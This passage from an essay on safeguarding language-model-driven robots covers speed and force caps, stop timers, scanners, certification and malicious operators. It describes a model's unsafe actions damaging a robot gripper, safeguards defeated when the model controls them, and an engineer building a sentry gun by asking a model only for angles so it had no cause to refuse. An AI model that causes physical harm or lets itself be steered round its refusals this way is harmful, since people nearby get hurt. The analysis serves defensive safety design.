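Claude could request a speed of 3, 300 or a negative number, and the cart would still not exceed its cap, because none of Claude's tools can change the cap. Collision energy rises with the square of speed, so the capped cart would hit someone with about a fourteenth of the energy it would have at 3 metres per second. Similar limits work for force. An electric motor pushes harder as it draws more current, so a controller can limit how hard an arm presses by limiting the current.

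A sensor wired to the controller can make the stop faster too. If a scanner on the cart detects a person and cuts the power within a tenth of a second, the cart travels 0.24 metres before it stops, 0.08 before braking and 0.16 while braking, compared with 1.36 metres for a surprised supervisor. The scanner works best together with the speed cap, since a cart moving at 3 metres per second would still need about two and a half metres to stop.

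The controller can also run a timer that stops the cart if no new instruction arrives from the model within, say, three seconds. The timer would stop the cart even after a blocked request, which leaves the connection up. It works only if the developer's program doesn't keep resending the old instruction. For a lift holding a crate, the timer should lock the lift in place instead of cutting its power.

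An independent limit is also easier to test than a refusal. An inspector can send the controller speeds far above the cap and confirm that the cap holds, and the result remains valid when the provider replaces the model. A refusal rate has to be measured again for each new model, and possibly for each new version of the developer's program.

However, the limit has to be separate and always on. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's layered approach, in which low-level systems such as collision avoidance come into play "when needed". Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it without help once the area is clear. If the model makes both decisions, its mistakes can defeat the safeguard. The car in Tempe had the manufacturer's emergency braking system, but that system was switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving.

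Physical caps would probably have prevented some of the damage that language models have already done. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, mentions researchers who let a leading model drive a robot's gripper directly. They stopped the tests on the real robot after the model's unsafe actions damaged hardware.

### Harm within the limits

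A cap on speed or force doesn't stop a harmful movement that stays within the cap. The software on Grover's robot ran the arm at a quarter of full speed and held back any movement that was too fast or out of bounds. None of the four completed harms, such as dropping a tablet into the children's snack bowl, broke these limits. The model's own caution was also mostly about movement. Of the 44 cautious remarks in its logs, 42 were about how the arm moved, such as not dragging the knife's blade, and only two were about who might get hurt.

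The mobility aid in Azeem and colleagues' study is a similar case. A robot could wheel it into a corner slowly and gently and still leave its owner unable to move. No limit would detect a robot that always asked a nondisabled person for help, either. Limits work on numbers the controller can measure, but these harms depend on who owns the object, who is nearby or what a substance is.

The maker of an arm that can pick up tools can't set one safe force for everything it might hold. A push of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour, is mild when a padded gripper spreads it over four square centimetres. Through a knife tip with an area of one square millimetre, the same push produces 400 times the pressure. A controller that limits each dose of a drug also needs a limit on the total over an hour or a day. If it allows 5 millilitres per command, a model that repeats the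 command 20 times delivers 100 millilitres.

Alt proposes a monitor that checks the meaning of an action as well as its speed, for example by comparing each liquid the robot is about to pour with the laboratory's records. This is promising where good records exist, but a kitchen has none. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that monitors with fixed rules are effective against explicit hazards but struggle when the instruction is neutral and the danger develops from the situation. These monitors also tend to abandon the task, when it might be better to turn off the stove and carry on cooking.

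A speed cap catches mistakes that the model's judgment can't reliably prevent, such as asking for 3 metres per second. Of the three safeguards, only the model might recognise a knife in a toy box without a person watching. A developer needs both, so the weak refusal results are more serious than they would be if a controller were enough on its own.

### Who checks the installation

The maker of a machine sold in the EU, and sometimes an outside body, must check its safety, and a model's test score can't replace that check. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, describes ASIMOV-Agentic, Google's newest safety benchmark, as necessary but insufficient. The benchmark measures how a model behaves under test conditions, but it doesn't certify the complete system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For the same reason, Alt warns against treating a good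 result in *SayDo* as a certificate.

The arm in Grover's experiment was a low-cost model that a hobbyist could buy, and the trials cost about $2.60 each. Anthropic may require a hobbyist who connects such an arm to Claude at home to have a stop button and independent limits, but neither Anthropic nor an inspector will check for them. Whether the arm has a force limit depends mostly on whether it came with one.

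The people who write the kits therefore have more influence over private builds than any regulator. Grover's software limited the arm's speed by default, and Grover recommends that such software also offer the check before the first movement. Providers such as Google and OpenAI could do the same in their sample code, where a timer and a speed cap would reach thousands of people who have never read a usage policy. Those people could remove the limits, but few hobbyists have a reason to.

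### When the operator is the danger

All three safeguards depend on the person in charge wanting them to work. If the model received only spoken directions and returned angles, the engineer who built the sentry gun didn't need to get past a refusal, because a request for angles gives the model no reason to refuse. Alt's best models did well because they were always given the information that revealed the danger. An operator who intends harm can leave that information out.

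A stop button doesn't protect against a malicious operator, because the operator holds it. The operator also chose the motors and can set any limit on them, or none. Even a limit set in good faith would do little to make a gun safer, because a mount that turns slowly within a narrow arc can still aim, and the bullet causes the harm. Adding more safeguards of this kind wouldn't help, because the same person would control them all.

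The safeguards work better when the person with bad intentions doesn't control the machine. If a warehouse worker tells a cart to run into a colleague, Claude may refuse, a supervisor may see what is happening, and the speed cap and scanner will still be working. To disable them, the worker would have to tamper with the cart in front of other people. A household robot whose maker has locked its limits offers similar protection against a violent family member, unless that person has the skill and time to rebuild the robot.
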